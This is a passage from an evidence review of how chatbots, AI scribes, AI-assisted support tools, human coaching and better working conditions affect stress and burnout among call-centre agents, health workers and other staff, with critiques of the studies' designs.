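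Two other ratings did not change significantly. Participants found the situation almost as demanding as before (3.40, then 3.28, p = 0.17), which makes sense because reflection doesn't reduce their workload. Their sense that they could cope rose from 2.97 to 3.14 (p = 0.07). This result is more disappointing because such a session should improve coping, though a larger study might confirm the increase.

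The study had no control group, and several things other than the chatbot could have lowered the stress ratings. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes away from their work. They wrote about a problem, which can help by itself, and one participant compared the session to keeping a journal. Some may have felt they should report an improvement after making the effort. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the questions from that of writing or conversation in general. A second group could have answered the same 11 questions on a plain form, with the same time off. If the form worked as well, an employer could use it instead of the chatbot.

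Software rated participants' messages as less stressed and less negative by the end of the session. However, the session opens with a question about what is most troubling and closes with one about opportunities, so even someone who felt no better would probably write more cheerfully towards the end.

The researchers measured participants only immediately after the session, so we don't know whether they still felt calmer the next morning or reacted differently to the next problem. The study also left out people who quit partway through, who may have disliked the session most. The participants were volunteers from a technology company. Their average stress was moderate, and few of them are likely to spend their days dealing with angry customers.

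Their comments help to explain who might benefit. Several liked having a set order for thinking through a problem. One participant, who was anxious about presenting to customers in a second language, left with a plan to use automatic captions and pause for questions. This is more a change to the situation than a reappraisal of it, and for many workers a plan may be the most valuable result. Others found the session too long for a small problem or disliked the imitation of empathy. One wanted less validation and more challenge, and another, who had already explained the problem to colleagues, resented having to relive it for a chatbot. An agent who has just talked over a bad call with a friend at the next desk could easily feel the same.

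### What scripted chatbots did for health workers

At least one large randomised trial with workers has tested an older type of chatbot, which follows conversations written in advance. Kleinau, Lamba and colleagues (2024) ran the trial in Malawi in late 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and reported it in *Effectiveness of a chatbot in improving the mental wellbeing of health workers*. The chatbot, Vitalk, led nurses and other health staff through short conversations about topics such as stress and relationships, with exercises in breathing, gratitude and questioning negative thoughts. Clinical psychologists and other health professionals at the company that made Vitalk wrote the conversations, and the version used in Malawi could not interpret free text.

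The researchers randomly assigned 1,584 health workers to the chatbot or to a web page with links to four self-help resources. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen 0.68 points more in the chatbot group (on a scale from 0 to 27). Burnout had fallen 0.58 points more (16 to 64) and anxiety 0.44 points more (0 to 21), but the differences in burnout and anxiety were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Resilience also rose more in the chatbot group.

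Kleinau and colleagues describe the effect as medium for the chatbot and small for the links, but they are comparing each group with its own starting point. Both groups improved, so the difference between them is what matters to an employer. Divided by the spread of starting scores, that difference is between 0.1 and 0.2 for depression, anxiety and burnout, which is small. An earlier Brazilian study of Vitalk's public version found much larger improvements, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, but had no comparison group. The two studies also differed in their users and software, so the missing comparison group can't explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust the 0.35 from the reflection study.

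Dropout makes even the small difference uncertain. Only 511 of the 1,584 workers completed the anxiety questionnaire both before and after, and the researchers analysed only those workers. More people dropped out of the chatbot group, largely because of technical problems. If those who found the chatbot useless were also more likely to quit, the results overstate its benefit. The groups weren't equally engaged either, since chatbot users spent an average of ten hours in the app while the others opened their links on about two days out of 56. Some of the researchers were Vitalk employees. The trial therefore justifies further research but doesn't firmly prove that the chatbot works.

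But the chatbot can hardly have displaced human care in Malawi, which had about one psychologist for every five million people. In a country with a working counselling service, an employer who offers a chatbot instead could displace human care.

A much smaller study shows that a good satisfaction score can mean little. *Vickybot, a Chatbot for Anxiety-Depressive Symptoms and Work-Related Burnout in Primary Care* (Anmella, Sanabra and colleagues, 2023) tested a chatbot in Barcelona that combined fixed exercises with some software that interpreted what users typed. Doctors and occupational health staff offered it to more than 300 people. Of these, 34, including 19 health workers, signed up and completed the first questionnaire. Nine completed the second two weeks later, and two completed the third. The eight people who answered a survey about the chatbot rated it 6.5 out of 7 on average.

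Burnout fell among the nine who remained (p = 0.04), while anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The burnout measure had only two questions and there was no comparison group, so this is very weak evidence. Three users set off the chatbot's suicide alert, and the research team phoned all three within eight hours. Even a tool for everyday work stress needs people available to respond to such alerts.

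*AI Chatbots for Psychological Health for Health Professionals* (Baek, Cha and Han, 2025) reviewed research published up to early 2024 and found ten relevant studies. Only the Malawi trial was randomised. Four of the ten found improvements in anxiety, depression or burnout, and one reported an increase in depressive symptoms.

### Programmes that use AI without conversation

Products sold as AI support can work in different ways, and the label may not describe the part that helps. Kim, Cha and Baek (2026), in *Alleviating Nurse Burnout With an Artificial Intelligence–Selected Mobile Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Intervention*, randomly assigned 162 South Korean nurses to written information about managing burnout or to a mobile app that held no conversation with them. The app's algorithm looked for earlier users with similar burnout and chose two of four sets of exercises for each nurse,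 one after the other, over four weeks. Nurses using the app did three 10- to 15-minute sessions a week.

Burnout fell more in the app group on all three of the trial's measures: exhaustion from patients, from work in general and from life as a whole. The trial tests relief from client-facing work more directly than most studies do. Job stress and coping did not differ significantly between the groups, so the nurses may have felt less worn out without their jobs becoming easier.

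The result doesn't show that the algorithm helped, because the comparison group read about the exercises but didn't do them. A random choice of the same exercises might have worked just as well. Kim and colleagues also analysed only 125 of the 162 nurses, after leaving out people with missing answers and 12 with unusual scores. Both exclusions could have changed the size of the benefit.

In one set of exercises, nurses watched other nurses' stories, including one titled "Am I an emotional outlet?", and then wrote about their own experience. Participants in the Care-Pilot study complained that the software had never done the job. Recordings of colleagues avoid this problem without giving the impression that someone is present. An employer could make such recordings without buying any AI.

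A general CBT app gave weaker results. In MacLellan, Fairchild and Button (2026), *The Effectiveness and Mechanisms of Action of App-Based Interventions*, 228 working adults with mild to moderate symptoms received a self-guided CBT app, a brain-training app or a place on a waiting list. The CBT app asked users to record and question their negative thoughts twice a day for four weeks, much as the 11 questions do in a single session. It did not reduce depression or anxiety, but it raised "workplace well-being" by 3.7 points after four weeks and 4.5 points after 12. That scale measures engagement, with statements such as "I am immersed in my work." An agent can be immersed in her work and still go home exhausted, so a buyer should check what a seller means by wellbeing. By week 12, 58% of the participants' data were missing.

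### Whether human coaches do better

The most direct comparison between human support and a chatbot built with a language model comes from executive coaching. *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, February 2026) reports a trial with 114 middle and senior managers, nearly all from an international education company. The trial randomly assigned them to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. Those with a coach met by video for an hour a week over four weeks. The coaches were accredited professionals with an average of over 14 years of experience. Those with the chatbot were supposed to use it over WhatsApp for an hour a week.

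The chatbot followed a script designed to help people reach their goals and used generative AI to write questions and summaries that fitted the conversation. The researchers did not name the language model. The managers used the chatbot in May 2024, so the trial doesn't show how a current model with a less scripted design would perform.

The table gives effect sizes after the month of coaching, compared with the waiting list. Positive numbers mean a better result than waiting.

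| Outcome | Human coach | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success with first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Success with second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Lower perceived stress | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Self-efficacy (confidence in handling problems) | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Hardiness (attitudes that help people cope) | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Human coaching produced statistically significant results on every measure except hardiness, while the chatbot did so only on self-efficacy. That apparent benefit is probably due to chance, because the chatbot group's self-efficacy barely changed during the month (an effect of 0.05) and the difference from the waiting list disappeared when de Haan and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics.

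The stress result is the most relevant to emotional support. Although the trial's title mentions wellbeing, the researchers used their main wellbeing questionnaire only before the coaching began, so perceived stress is the closest measure they have from afterwards. They describe a four-question stress scale with a maximum score of 20 but report averages between 22 and 25, presumably because they used a longer version. This slip calls for some caution but is no reason to dismiss the result.

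The groups were also too small to rule out a useful benefit from the chatbot. With about 38 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.64, roughly a 50% chance of detecting 0.45, and about a 14% chance of detecting 0.2. The chatbot's true effect on the first goal could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.25 and 0.65, so it may have a small or even medium benefit despite the nonsignificant result.

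The two coached groups need to be compared directly, because having more significant results in one column does not by itself show that humans did better. On the published averages, managers with a human coach reported less stress than those with the chatbot, by roughly half a standard deviation, and did better on their second goal by about the same amount. Self-efficacy was almost identical in the two groups. This is reasonable evidence that human coaching reduced stress more in this company, although it comes from one small trial that was not preregistered.

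### Why the managers' chatbot fell behind

Low use is an obvious explanation. The chatbot's users averaged 4.79 sessions of about 18 minutes, or 86 minutes in total, although the researchers had asked for four hours. Twelve of the 37 managers in the chatbot group never used it, while one of the 38 in the human group didn't take up the coaching.

Excluding the people who didn't take part raises the chatbot's effect on the first goal from 0.20 to 0.42, which is still not statistically significant, and leaves its effect on stress close to zero. Even 0.42 could be an overestimate, because the managers who persisted may have been more motivated to begin with. Stress was the only outcome related to time spent with the chatbot, and managers who used it more reported more stress. De Haan and colleagues interpret this correlation the other way round, which appears to be an error. The most likely explanation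 is that stressed people looked for help, and the correlation alone doesn't show that the chatbot did any harm.

People also find it harder to skip an appointment with someone who is waiting for them than to ignore a WhatsApp message, so some of the human coach's advantage may come from the appointment rather than from what the coach said. A fairer test would schedule the chatbot session in a protected half-hour on the rota, which a supervisor could arrange at little cost.

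Disappointment is another possible explanation, since managers in the chatbot group knew that others had a human coach, and four of them asked for one. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment that makes this explanation less convincing, in which 81 students received human coaching, an "AI coach" or no coaching. The AI coach was a human using an avatar and a distorted voice, and it worked as well as the openly human one. Believing that the coach was a machine apparently made little difference when the coaching was good.

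The researchers' interests could bias the findings in different directions. One has a commercial interest in the chatbot, which makes its poor results more believable. Another has a commercial interest in the hardiness questionnaire, and the lead researcher works at a centre for coaching, a profession that benefits if humans do better than chatbots. The researchers mention both commercial interests in the acknowledgements but report no conflict in the formal disclosure statement.

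Frontline staff face a different choice. Few call centres would pay for four hours of executive coaching per agent, and the coaches in this trial donated their time. An agent's alternative to a chatbot may be a talk with a supervisor, or no support at all. De Haan and colleagues also mention interviews in which junior employees valued a similar chatbot because their human mentors were mostly unavailable. That is a reason to test chatbots with such staff, but it doesn't show that chatbots reduce their stress.

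A newer trial should compare human and AI coaches more precisely. In *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026) registered a plan to assign about 200 employees of a financial services firm to human or AI coaching, both supplied by the same unnamed coaching platform. The trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4, and the analysis will include everyone assigned, even those who don't take part. Coaching runs until March 2027 and the trial until July 2027.

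Even so, employers will learn little about emotional strain from the study, because its main outcomes concern leadership, confidence and job performance, not burnout or stress. It also has no group without coaching, so if both groups improve equally, coaching might have helped both or neither. And if De Vaan and colleagues find no significant difference between the groups, that won't show that the AI coach is as good as a human one.

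### Getting people to use the support

The managers' low use is typical of unpaid, optional tools. In Malawi, 45% of chatbot users said lack of time had kept them from using the app more, and 30% said it took too long. People who spend all day being patient with others may not want to answer questions during their break, and ten minutes in a quiet room could be better for them.

Engagement looks much better in paid research. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 60 adults in a university community to discuss their stress with a chatbot every other day for four weeks, and offered them €60 for taking part. The participants completed 772 of 780 possible sessions. Unpaid agents will almost certainly be less committed to such sessions after a shift.

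Both of the study's chatbots used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, remembered earlier conversations and recommended coping skills such as calming the body or dealing with conflict. One also received data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a ring that the participant wore, and compared each day with that person's usual pattern. Workplace products could copy this feature. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% with the ring data and by 3.6% without it, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

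The researchers did not assign people to groups randomly, and the advertisement for one group offered the chance to try a smart ring, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study had no group without a chatbot and excluded people with a mental health diagnosis. Participants with the ring did praise the personalisation more often (44% against 14%). An agent might accept a chatbot that uses her sleep data if the data stay with her, but she would have good reason to refuse if her employer could see them.

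Larger reviews of the general population are more encouraging than these small studies. Shimgekar and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which mental health chatbots had modest to moderate benefits, with larger benefits for chatbots that generate their own text. They also cite evidence that the benefits of digital stress programmes shrink considerably after correction for small-study bias, which occurs when small studies are more likely to be published if their results are good. These findings make it plausible that a language model can help a distressed worker, but they don't establish how much it would help someone who returns to the same rude callers the next morning, because users in the general population may have problems that are easier to leave behind.

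### The Oxford trial

A much larger trial could settle some of this. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and William Fleming of the University of Oxford are studying a generative AI coaching chatbot among 38,000 office employees of a multinational across 96 countries, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI, performance, and wellbeing*. The chatbot offers help with projects, relationships at work and stress. A coaching company built it, but the Foundation, a British charity, funds the research. This makes the trial more independent than one that a vendor pays for, though the company still has a large stake in the results.

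The trial lasts 18 months. Everyone eventually gets the chatbot, but the researchers randomly choose who gets it first. If one agent gets it in January and another in September, the researchers can use the second agent until September to estimate what would have happened to the first without the chatbot. Employers often find this easier to accept than refusing half their staff altogether. The drawback is that the comparison ends once the last group has access, so the trial can measure long-term effects only while some people are still waiting.

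The researchers will survey workers about stress, mental health and job satisfaction. They will also use company records of pay, promotions and departures, because these also cover people who leave or never answer a survey.

With 19,000 people in each of two groups, such a trial could detect an effect of about 0.03. If only a fifth of them answered the surveys, it could still detect an effect of about 0.06. Effects that small could be real without making a noticeable difference to anyone, so the size of the benefit will matter more than its statistical significance.

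The Nuffield Foundation's account of the project does not include results yet. The results will describe office staff in general, many of whom rarely deal with clients. The researchers plan to compare job roles, and if they report results for customer-facing teams separately, those would be far more useful to a call centre than the overall average.

### What to offer after a hard shift

Guided reflection is cheap to try and suits a worker who keeps going over one incident, particularly a disagreement with a colleague or supervisor that she can do something about. It should be voluntary and take place in paid time, and workers should be able to stop early. Staff who would rather take a twenty-minute walk should be able to do that instead. To test whether the chatbot adds anything, an employer can give half the volunteers the same questions on paper.

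For strain that has lasted for weeks, the nurses' exercises have better evidence than a single conversation, although the trial lasted only a month. Stories from experienced staff would be worth including, especially for people who work alone at home. An employer that wants a chatbot to deliver the exercises should keep them fixed and check that the software follows them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not systematically check their chatbot's replies, even though the session depended on the chatbot following the sequence.

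An employer that already pays for human coaching or counselling has little reason to replace it with a chatbot. The managers' trial was small and used a dated chatbot, but its evidence on stress favours the human coach. A chatbot might still be useful between appointments or on night shifts, when no one else is available. An employer that adds one should keep appointments at their current length and check whether staff start to cancel them.

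## Comparing emotional support with lighter work and better conditions

Reframing panels and reflection sessions may help an agent cope with a bad call, but they don't improve the next one. An agent who spends her break coming to terms with a passenger's anger about a lost bag may return to another passenger with the same complaint. Her employer could instead give her a tool that finds bags sooner, or hire enough agents that nobody spends an hour on hold. No trial appears to have compared all three approaches. Separate studies give some idea of which helps most, but they cover different jobs and often measure different things.

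### Help with finding the answer

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. Some got an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies and linked to the relevant instructions. They could edit or ignore the suggestions.

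The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people were available to train the agents. The researchers could therefore compare changes in agents' chats after they got the assistant with changes over the same months among agents without it. This is weaker than a randomised trial because managers chose who went first, though reportedly to keep enough of each team at work.

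Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and their clients became politer. The tone of clients' messages, scored from −1 to 1, averaged 0.14, and the assistant raised it by 0.18, about half a standard deviation. Clients asked for a manager almost 25% less often, in roughly 4.5% of chats instead of 6%. Among agents in their first six months, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25%.

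These are indirect signs of wellbeing, because nobody asked the agents how they felt. Their messages stayed as cheerful as before, but they had to sound cheerful whatever they felt. The turnover result is the least certain of the three. People quit only once, so the researchers couldn't compare each agent before and after she got the assistant, and the company may have given it to agents it expected to keep. Higher pay is another possible explanation, since managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's income and thought the assistant may have helped agents earn more.

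Agents also dealt with more clients, so requests for a manager fell less per hour than per chat. If an agent got 25% fewer requests per chat but her chats per hour rose by 15%, she would get about 14% fewer requests per hour.

It is unclear how much of this came from help with the task. The developers had trained the assistant to favour empathetic replies as well as useful ones, and it made agents' English more fluent. Clients may have been politer because the replies came sooner, sounded kinder or were easier to understand. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), Zhang and Narayandas likewise found that AI suggestions sped up replies and improved clients' tone, so their results don't separate these explanations either.

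Some of the benefit seems to have come from learning. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Knowing what to do probably makes an angry client less stressful, though the researchers measured only speed.

The system is also several years out of date, as the company introduced it before ChatGPT existed. A current model would probably give better answers. It could also handle many of these chats without an agent, which would change the mix of clients agents meet.

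### Help with paperwork

Studies of doctors come closer to measuring strain because many use a burnout questionnaire. Cutting paperwork is an obvious way to reduce that strain. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) cites a study in which doctors spent two hours on records and related desk work for every hour with patients. Language models can reduce this desk work by drafting replies to patients' messages, or by listening to an appointment and drafting the medical note. The doctor is supposed to check each draft.

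*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of such tools and other medical AI. An early study among them, by Garcia and colleagues (2024), gave 162 doctors replies drafted by GPT-4. It had no comparison group, and about 30% of the doctors did not answer the second survey.

Randomised trials of AI note-taking tools followed. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual. Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 clinicians another tool, Abridge, in stages and in random order.

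All three studies used the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index. As *Workforce nurturing* explains, people answer questions about exhaustion from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and their score is the average of their answers.

| Study | Design | Change in exhaustion (0 to 4) | What did not change significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted replies (Garcia) | Before and after, 5 weeks | −0.33 | Time spent on messages |
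| Note-taking (Lukac) | Randomised, 12 weeks | −0.27 | Time spent on notes with DAX |
| Note-taking (Afshar) | Randomised, 24 weeks | −0.44, combined with detachment from others | Professional fulfilment |

If exhaustion scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the two randomised results are effect sizes of roughly 0.35 and 0.55. The scripted chatbot in Malawi reduced burnout with an effect size of 0.1 to 0.2. This comparison favours help with paperwork, but it isn't fair, because the health workers in Malawi without the chatbot still got self-help resources, while the doctors without note-taking software got nothing new.

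Workers who are less exhausted aren't necessarily more satisfied with their jobs. Consultant360, a medical news site, quotes Afshar and colleagues' conclusion that the software "did not significantly increase professional fulfillment". A doctor may be less tired and still feel that she spends too much of her day on work that has little to do with medicine.

### Why doctors might feel better without saving much time

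In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, doctors using the AI scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those without AI, while another scribe, DAX, made no significant difference. Ratings of how demanding the work felt fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale that goes up to 400. DAX seems to have given doctors at least as much relief as Nabla, even though it saved less time.

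Other evidence suggests that time is only part of the explanation. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI note-taking with 6,770 who didn't. One of the researchers, Rebecca Mishuris, thinks the time saved is too small to explain the changes in burnout.

Perhaps the software makes appointments easier. A doctor who doesn't have to type can look at her patient, and she no longer has to remember everything until she has time to write it down. Similarly, a call centre agent may find it harder to type up a complaint during the call than to be shouted at by the caller. This would explain why the power company's agents liked automatic transcripts but ignored labels describing callers' emotions.

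Alternatively, doctors may have overestimated the benefit. They knew whether they had the software, and people who volunteer to try a product often want it to work. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* gives good reason to suspect this. Most doctors in the pilot reported saving hours a week outside clinic time, but computer logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The survey and the logs covered somewhat different groups, but the gap is large. The pilot also found no significant change in burnout.

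*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes two other studies in which overall burnout did not change significantly. In one of them, clinicians who used the software in more than 60% of appointments felt less detached from their work than those who used it less, but this may be because clinicians who were already coping well were more willing to use it.

The randomised trials are a much better guide than the more dramatic figures buyers will probably see. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, for example, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no comparison group and the results cover only 263 of the 451 participants.

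Gong and colleagues combined three studies and found that exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points. Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new workplace would probably lie, runs from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, so another hospital could see a large benefit, none, or some harm. They present this as evidence about note-taking, but one of the three studies is Garcia's trial of drafted replies, so the evidence for note-taking alone is weaker than it appears. They rate the certainty that note-taking reduces burnout as low.

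Hospitals could also hire people to take notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a programme at two emergency departments in which human note-takers cut documentation time by 36%. That study had a different design and setting from Lukac's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a hospital that replaces its human note-takers with software shouldn't assume that its doctors will have less to do.

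### When help with the task adds work

Some medical AI makes the job harder. Gong and colleagues describe a children's emergency department that introduced software to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after which workload ratings rose from 43 to 57. In another hospital, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read prostate scans with AI, up from 15.7, and their workload did not change significantly.

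The results may differ because note-taking software replaces a chore that doctors already had, whereas these two systems gave staff something extra to look at. An airline could make the same mistake by giving agents a tool that flags every possible complaint and expecting them to respond to each flag while still taking the next call within ten seconds.

Even a tool that takes over a chore leaves some checking to do. Sucharitrak notes that the AI in Lukac's trial made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. She argues that AI tends to move work, from writing to checking and potentially from doctors to nurses and assistants. Most studies would miss work that moves to other staff because they survey only the people who use the tool. For example, if agents close complaints faster by forwarding the difficult parts to the baggage office, the agents will report less strain while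 the baggage staff have more.

### Better moods after a day with a chatbot

An experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, gives some evidence that help with work can improve people's mood even when nobody is trying to comfort them. In 2024, staff spent a day developing ideas for products, packaging and marketing. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports results for 791 people, 776 of whom provided complete data. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4.

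Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. The researchers combined enthusiasm, energy and excitement into one score, and anxiety, frustration and distress into another. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group's change and that of people who worked alone without AI.

| Group | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Alone with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 |
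| Pair without AI | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Pair with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 |

The fall in negative feelings among pairs with AI was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics. The other results for people with AI remained significant.

Using the chatbot for help with ideas increased positive feelings by close to a medium effect, although it wasn't designed to offer emotional support. People using it also produced better ideas, so progress on the task may have lifted their mood. The chatbot's friendly tone may have helped too.

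But the workshop lasted only one day, and the novelty may have worn off by the next week. Staff had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who didn't get to use it may have been disappointed. Anxiety during a product workshop is also very different from burnout or the stress of being shouted at.

The experiment also doesn't show that a chatbot can replace a colleague. Most of the paired colleagues didn't know each other well and worked together by video. An agent gets more support from a friend who has taken the same kind of calls for years than from a colleague like this. Mood was best in the group that had both a colleague and the chatbot.

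*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* reports a similar pattern among clinicians assessing mental health patients. They rated their wellbeing during assessments at 4.7 out of 6 when an AI tool supplied information about the patient, and 3.8 when they had only the usual referral. The score included confidence and uncertainty, so better information would raise it almost by definition. Still, some anxiety at work comes from not knowing enough, and reassurance does little to relieve it.

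### Programmes for individuals

Employers were buying meditation apps and resilience courses long before chatbots were available. In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), William Fleming, one of the researchers running the Oxford trial of a coaching chatbot, compared survey answers from 46,336 workers at 233 organisations in the United Kingdom. Workers who had used programmes such as mindfulness, resilience training or wellbeing apps were no better off than those who hadn't. The main exception was volunteering.

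Fleming's study is large, but it can't show how participants would have fared without the programmes. Workers who already feel bad may be more likely to sign up, which would hide a real benefit. The surveys were also done before employers could offer chatbots built on language models.

Trials tend to be more favourable. *Effectiveness of a bite-sized web-based intervention to improve healthcare worker wellbeing* tested WISER, a programme of short exercises that health workers received in ten text messages. Their wellbeing improved compared with that of people on a waiting list, and their emotional exhaustion was still lower a year later. Gong and colleagues also include Baek and Cha's (2025) four-week trial of an AI-tailored burnout app among 120 South Korean nurses. Burnout from dealing with patients fell from 62.6 to 42.0 among nurses with the app, which is a very large fall, though it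 compares the nurses only with their own starting point.

These findings can fit together. A programme may help people who agree to join a trial and finish it, yet make little difference across a company where few people use it. Its benefits may also fade because the job keeps causing the same strain. Fleming's results are a reason to doubt that offering a support tool will improve average wellbeing, but they don't show that the tool is useless to everyone who wants it.

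### Staffing, breaks and control over the job

Improving working conditions instead of offering personal support is often sensible, but much of the evidence for it is also correlational. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, Linda Aiken and colleagues (2002) found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 23% higher odds of burnout. Badly staffed hospitals may have other problems that contribute to burnout, so hiring more nurses might not reduce it by that much.

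Sucharitrak cites a national survey of American emergency nurses in which 10.6% gave burnout as a reason for leaving a job, while better pay elsewhere and too few staff both ranked higher. A chatbot doesn't raise nurses' pay or reduce the number of patients they have.

Experimental evidence supports short breaks. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu et al., 2022) pooled 22 samples and found that breaks of up to ten minutes gave people more energy and reduced fatigue, with effect sizes of about 0.35. These effects are short-term, like those of most support tools, and don't show that breaks prevent burnout. But they are another reason to give the comparison group in a chatbot trial a break as long as the chatbot session.

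*Display Rules Versus Display Autonomy* (Goldberg and Grandey, 2007) reports an experiment even closer to the agent's situation, in which volunteers took three calls in a simulated call centre. Some had to sound enthusiastic and hide their frustration, while others could decide for themselves how to behave. Those who had to follow the rules were more exhausted afterwards and made more mistakes on order forms. Surface acting accounted for the difference in exhaustion. An employer could get some of the benefit of autonomy at almost no cost by letting agents be courteous and calm instead of insisting that they sound delighted.

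A hostile caller in the same simulation also increased exhaustion, which is a good reason to let agents end abusive calls. Nobody appears to have tested such a policy in a randomised trial, so its effect on burnout is unknown. If ending a call lowers an agent's resolution rate, and therefore her bonus, she will stay on the line. A workable rule might let agents hang up after one clear warning and leave the call out of their performance figures. A supervisor could review a sample of these calls to check that agents aren't hanging up on people who are merely upset.

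Most of these changes are beyond an individual worker's control, with or without AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 7,137 office workers, which measured how they used their time but not how they felt. Those who got Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. People could answer email faster on their own, whereas changing meetings required others to cooperate. Similarly, an airline agent can use AI to write faster, but she can't use it to lengthen the gap between calls or waive a fee.

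### Who gets the time a tool saves

Help with the task and better conditions overlap, because an employer can use the time a tool saves to improve the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. That is nearly an hour of an eight-hour shift, enough for an agent who takes 60 calls to have almost a minute more after each one.

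Agents might not get lighter work, because the company could employ fewer of them or expect each one to handle more chats. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that companies commonly raise performance targets when too many agents meet them. If that happened, agents might be less strained for a few months, then face the same pressure as before while working faster. A study that ended before the targets changed would miss the return of that pressure.

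A tool for emotional support saves no time on calls, so the employer has no saved time to share with workers. It can also take the place of something more useful. Suppose agents ask for a second person on the night shift, and the airline buys them a wellbeing chatbot instead. If the airline would otherwise have hired someone, the fair comparison is between the chatbot and the extra colleague, even though the chatbot may be good and agents may rate it highly. Most studies compare a tool with nothing or with a waiting list, so the airline can't use them to judge whether it made the better choice.

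Employers can offer emotional support while also lightening work and improving conditions. Hiring takes months, but a reflection session can start tomorrow. Some strain will also remain even in a well-run job. An agent who cancels a booking for someone whose husband has just died may be upset even if the refund is generous and she has plenty of time, and talking about it could help her. Personal support can also lead to better conditions if workers choose to tell their employer which problems keep coming up.

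In practice, employers can end up providing a language model instead of lighter work and better conditions, because it is cheaper and quicker. Employers can guard against this by asking staff which changes they want before buying anything, and by setting a date for deciding on each. If the date passes and the software is the only change, the employer has used it in place of better conditions.

### Matching the help to the cause

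An employer should first find out what is causing workers strain, since help that suits one cause may be useless for another. The table shows the most suitable help for common causes.

| Source of strain | Help that addresses it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the answer while a client waits | Suggested answers, links to instructions, training | Politer clients and fewer requests for a manager, but no measure of exhaustion |
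| Writing notes during or after each conversation | AI or human note-taking | Less exhaustion among doctors in randomised trials; some other studies found no change |
| Answering a pile of routine messages | Drafted replies that workers can discard | Less exhaustion in one study without a comparison group |
| Clients angry about a rule or a recurring fault | Fix the fault, or let agents make exceptions | Less exhaustion among workers with more autonomy, in a survey |
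| Too many clients and too little rest | More staff, longer gaps between calls, protected breaks | Correlational for staffing; short-term experiments for breaks |
| Having to sound cheerful all day | Looser display rules | Less exhaustion in a simulated call centre |
| Abuse and threats | Warnings and the right to end the call | No trial of the policy; hostile calls increase exhaustion |
| Taking an ordinary insult personally | A colleague's view, or a reframing message | Inconclusive for reframing by AI |
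| Going over an incident after work | A colleague, counsellor or coach, or guided reflection | Less stress with human coaching in one small trial; uncertain for chatbots |

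## Deciding which client contacts should stay with human staff

An employer can also protect human agents by sending the angriest clients to a chatbot, which insults don't harm. The usual objection is that clients prefer people when a problem is complex or emotional, which would mean that the clients who wear agents out are also the ones who most want to talk to a person.

### Where the claim comes from

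Das Swain and colleagues make this claim in their paper on Care-Pilot and support it with a Forbes column from 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Surveys from the same year also found a preference for people. In CGS's *Consumer expectations are high for personalized interactions and secure management of data* (2018), a survey of more than 500 people, nearly half of British respondents and about 40% of Americans preferred a human agent for anything beyond a simple request. CGS runs call centres for other companies, so it had a commercial interest in this result. eMarketer's *Consumers Still Prefer Humans Over Chatbots* describes another 2018 survey, in which 55% of American internet users preferred live help and 46% would still have preferred a human if a chatbot saved them ten minutes.

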